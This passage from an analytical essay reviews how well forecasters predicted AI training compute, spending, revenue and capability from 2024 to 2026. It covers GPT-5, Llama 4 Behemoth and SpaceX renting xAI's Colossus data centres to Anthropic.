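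For 2026, Dean probably underestimated how much the leading lab, OpenAI, would spend and overestimated how much compute it would get. He expected compute to get roughly 1.4 times cheaper each year, but rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. His forecast of $30 billion for an average of 4 million H100e works out to $0.86 per H100e-hour, and even the $40 billion in his other cost table gives only $1.14.

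The largest error is in the last step, where Dean assumed that 40% of a lab's compute would go into training runs. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million out of a $6.8 billion compute bill, or 7%. Using 7% in his calculation cuts the predicted run from 4×10^27 to 7×10^26 FLOP, not far above the estimate for Grok 4. The two percentages measure slightly different things, because some of the 40% would have gone to training that never led to a released model. Dean had labelled his section on how labs divide their compute "a best guess not an informed forecast".

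AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, judging compute growth mostly on pace, "with the possible exception of growth in the largest training run". Its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, though it stressed how uncertain this was. If a company has done one secretly, the eightfold error in the table could be wrong.

The next run Dean forecasts looks even less likely. He expects the leading lab to finish a 2×10^28 FLOP run by March 2027. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, that run would cost $37 billion, three-quarters of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A cluster of a million H100e would need a little over two years to complete it.

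### Forecasts of revenue and capability

The forecasts of scale came from people who follow AI chips closely. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from a wider group over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests correcting for this because what a chief executive promised in six months usually took six to eighteen.

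The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the combined rate was $100 billion in July. Todd acknowledged that he had also underestimated the pace of progress. He had predicted that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but models reached 94% by September.

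Forecasts for 2025 alone had been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for simple computer tasks was 60% and the result was 72.6%, while the forecast for a test of hacking skill was 20 points too low. Revenue surprised people more than test scores did that year. AI Futures Project notes that survey respondents underpredicted the AI companies' total 2025 revenue by about half, but overpredicted the best model's result on a coding test, expecting 88% when it scored 81%.

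AI 2027 is at most a weak counterexample. Its own grading found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the scenario was one of the most aggressive forecasts published, and the grading stops before 2026. Progress was still faster than superforecasters had predicted. AI 2027 also gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months, whereas the project now estimates the real gap at zero to two months. A forecast that assumed a single, best-funded winner would have missed how small the gap is.

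### GPT-5, a smaller run on a larger budget

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, or perhaps $7.5 billion on later figures. If its largest training run had grown in proportion, GPT-5 would have taken 1.5 to 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6×10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 took 1.2 to 3.5×10^26, so a forecast based on spending would have been three to ten times too high.

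New post-training methods explain how a smaller model could do better, but OpenAI could have applied them to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a small model for much longer. Epoch AI gives several reasons why OpenAI probably did neither. The methods still needed many experiments, which take more time and chips on a large model because the model has to attempt every practice task. Good training tasks were also scarce, and people had to design them.

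Above all, OpenAI was in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one.

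The largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year, which comes to a factor of 56 over the two and a half years after GPT-4. Most of the best models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-5 was an extreme case of this gap. The labs that ran the largest training runs often didn't have the best models, and an outsider who assumed they did would have overestimated the compute used for most of the best models by a factor of nearly 20.

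In the same September 2025 article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training could not keep growing so fast without a larger total budget, but acknowledged that a shortage of data or practice tasks might delay the increase.

The prediction is plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI is not known to have disclosed the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. OpenAI had enough hardware, since the two buildings open at Abilene early in 2026 could have completed a training run as large as the highest estimate for GPT-4.5 in about 53 days. GPT-6 scored 16 points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index, a gain that would take about 12 times the compute with unchanged methods. The compute it actually needed depends on how fast efficiency improved. If efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, the run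 would have needed about 2.9×10^26 FLOP, which is inside the range for GPT-4.5, but with tenfold improvement a year it would have needed no more compute than GPT-5.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 while still training it. The model had nearly 2 trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token. Meta used it to help train the smaller Llama 4 models and claimed that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several mathematics and science tests.

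The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May that Meta had postponed the release of Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, according to the *New York Times*, Meta had finished training it but was holding it back because of poor internal results, and leaders of the company's new AI lab were discussing whether to abandon it. Meta is not known to have released it since. Epoch AI judges that Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from competing labs.

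Meta never published the cost of training Behemoth, but it disclosed enough to estimate it. It reported more than 30 trillion training tokens for the Llama 4 family. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion, its pre-training took about 5.2×10^25 FLOP, or 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's estimate is more than three times GPT-4's compute, which would fit a somewhat larger number of tokens or a lot of post-training. At the speed Meta reported on 32,000 chips, the run would take 48 days and cost about $74 million at $2 per chip-hour.

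Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was $72.2 billion, roughly a thousand times the cost of Behemoth's final training run. Behemoth suggests that a company can own a great many chips, train a model several times larger than GPT-4 and still have nothing it wants to sell. It can't show that a huge investment in one model failed, because the final run was such a small part of the budget. Meta then spent on people, paying about $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of the data company Scale AI and putting Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. By September 2026, Meta's best model still scored lower on Epoch AI's index than the best models from the other four large American labs.

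### xAI's data centres and their tenants

Between May 2024 and January 2026, xAI raised $37 billion by selling shares and built data centres faster than anyone else. By mid-2026, its two Colossus sites near Memphis held the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100 GPUs. An outsider judging from the funding would have expected xAI to use all of that compute for its own Grok models.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February, disclosed the price in its prospectus later in May, by which time the deal also included part of Colossus 2. SpaceX soon had other tenants, and then a much larger contract with Anthropic.

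| Terms published | Customer | Payment per month | Capacity or total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2026 | Anthropic | $1.25bn | About 325,000 chips |
| June 2026 | Google | $0.92bn from October | About 110,000 chips |
| June 2026 | Reflection AI | $0.15bn | Up to $6.3bn through 2029 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, enlarged | about $3.1bn from December | Up to $120.5bn into 2029 |

Reflection AI is a start-up that develops open-weight models, and its terms come from Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. Reports of Google's contract disagree about when it begins. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) has payments starting in October 2025, while Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) has October 2026. The later date is right, because 33 monthly payments come to the $30 billion that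 both the price and the reported total require, and the earlier date would give $41 billion. (The $38.7 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.)

SpaceX had a technical reason to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. That made the site less useful to SpaceX for large training runs than its size suggests. Anthropic at first planned to use it to serve subscribers, which does not require fast links between sites. SpaceX kept most of Colossus 2, and according to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), it was training Grok 5 there in May.

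The amount of compute Anthropic rented depends on the types of chips. About 230,000 of the 325,000 chips were at Colossus 1. If the rest were newer chips of about 2.5 H100e each, Anthropic was renting about 515,000 H100e at about $3.30 per H100e-hour. At that price, the $5.0 billion that SpaceX received from its largest customer in the third quarter would have bought nearly 700,000 H100e. The price in Google's contract, about $4.50, had implied only 500,000. Anthropic's total for the quarter was therefore probably closer to 1.8 million than 1.6 million.

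In September, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus, gave the maximum value of Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX as $84.5 billion. The public prospectus, a month later, gave $120.5 billion. At $3.30 to $4.50 per H100e-hour, the contract's monthly payments of $3.1 billion would rent 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e, about as much as Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025. A year of those payments comes to $37 billion, as much as xAI raised in share sales in less than two years.

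The October terms also made it harder for Anthropic to leave. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the first terms let either side give 90 days' notice of termination after the first three months, and quotes Elon Musk as writing that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's". The October terms rule out notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other, so Anthropic will pay until at least April or May. Its payments from the start of December would total between $12 billion and $19 billion, compared with $3.75 billion under the old terms.

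Investors bought xAI's shares to finance a rival to Anthropic, but their money ended up paying for compute that Anthropic uses. Outsiders could use xAI's funding to estimate how many chips would be installed near Memphis, but not to reliably predict whose models would run on them.

### Where the errors arose

Forecasts of money were the most accurate, and they were more often too low than too high. Cottier's trend, Dean's forecast of the compute bill, and the revenue forecasts from AI 2027 and the superforecasters were all too low, each by less than a factor of two. Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar run and Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast were too high by similar amounts. AI 2027 overestimated the leading company's valuation but underestimated its revenue, so investors valued the company at a lower multiple of revenue than the scenario assumed.

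The worst errors came from estimating the size of training runs from a lab's chips, and all of them were overestimates. The world's chip supply and the leading lab's share of it were easier to forecast. Forecasters wrongly assumed that a lab would put a large, steady share of its chips into one model. Dean's estimate was too high by a factor of about eight, and anyone who scaled up GPT-4.5 to predict GPT-5 was too high by a factor of three to ten. In the xAI case, the chips existed but another lab used them, so the inference failed at the same step for a different reason.

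Most forecasters underestimated how capable models would become. Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, and Todd predicted a mathematics score one third as high as the one models reached. AI 2027 overestimated capability for 2025, and so did anyone who expected Behemoth to lead because of its size.

In capability forecasts, overestimating the size of training runs partly offsets underestimating algorithmic progress. An eightfold error in the size of a run corresponds to about 13.5 points on Epoch AI's index, or nearly a year of recent progress. A forecaster who expected runs eight times too large and no algorithmic progress for a year would therefore have predicted roughly the right capability. This makes accurate capability forecasts weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of training compute were right.
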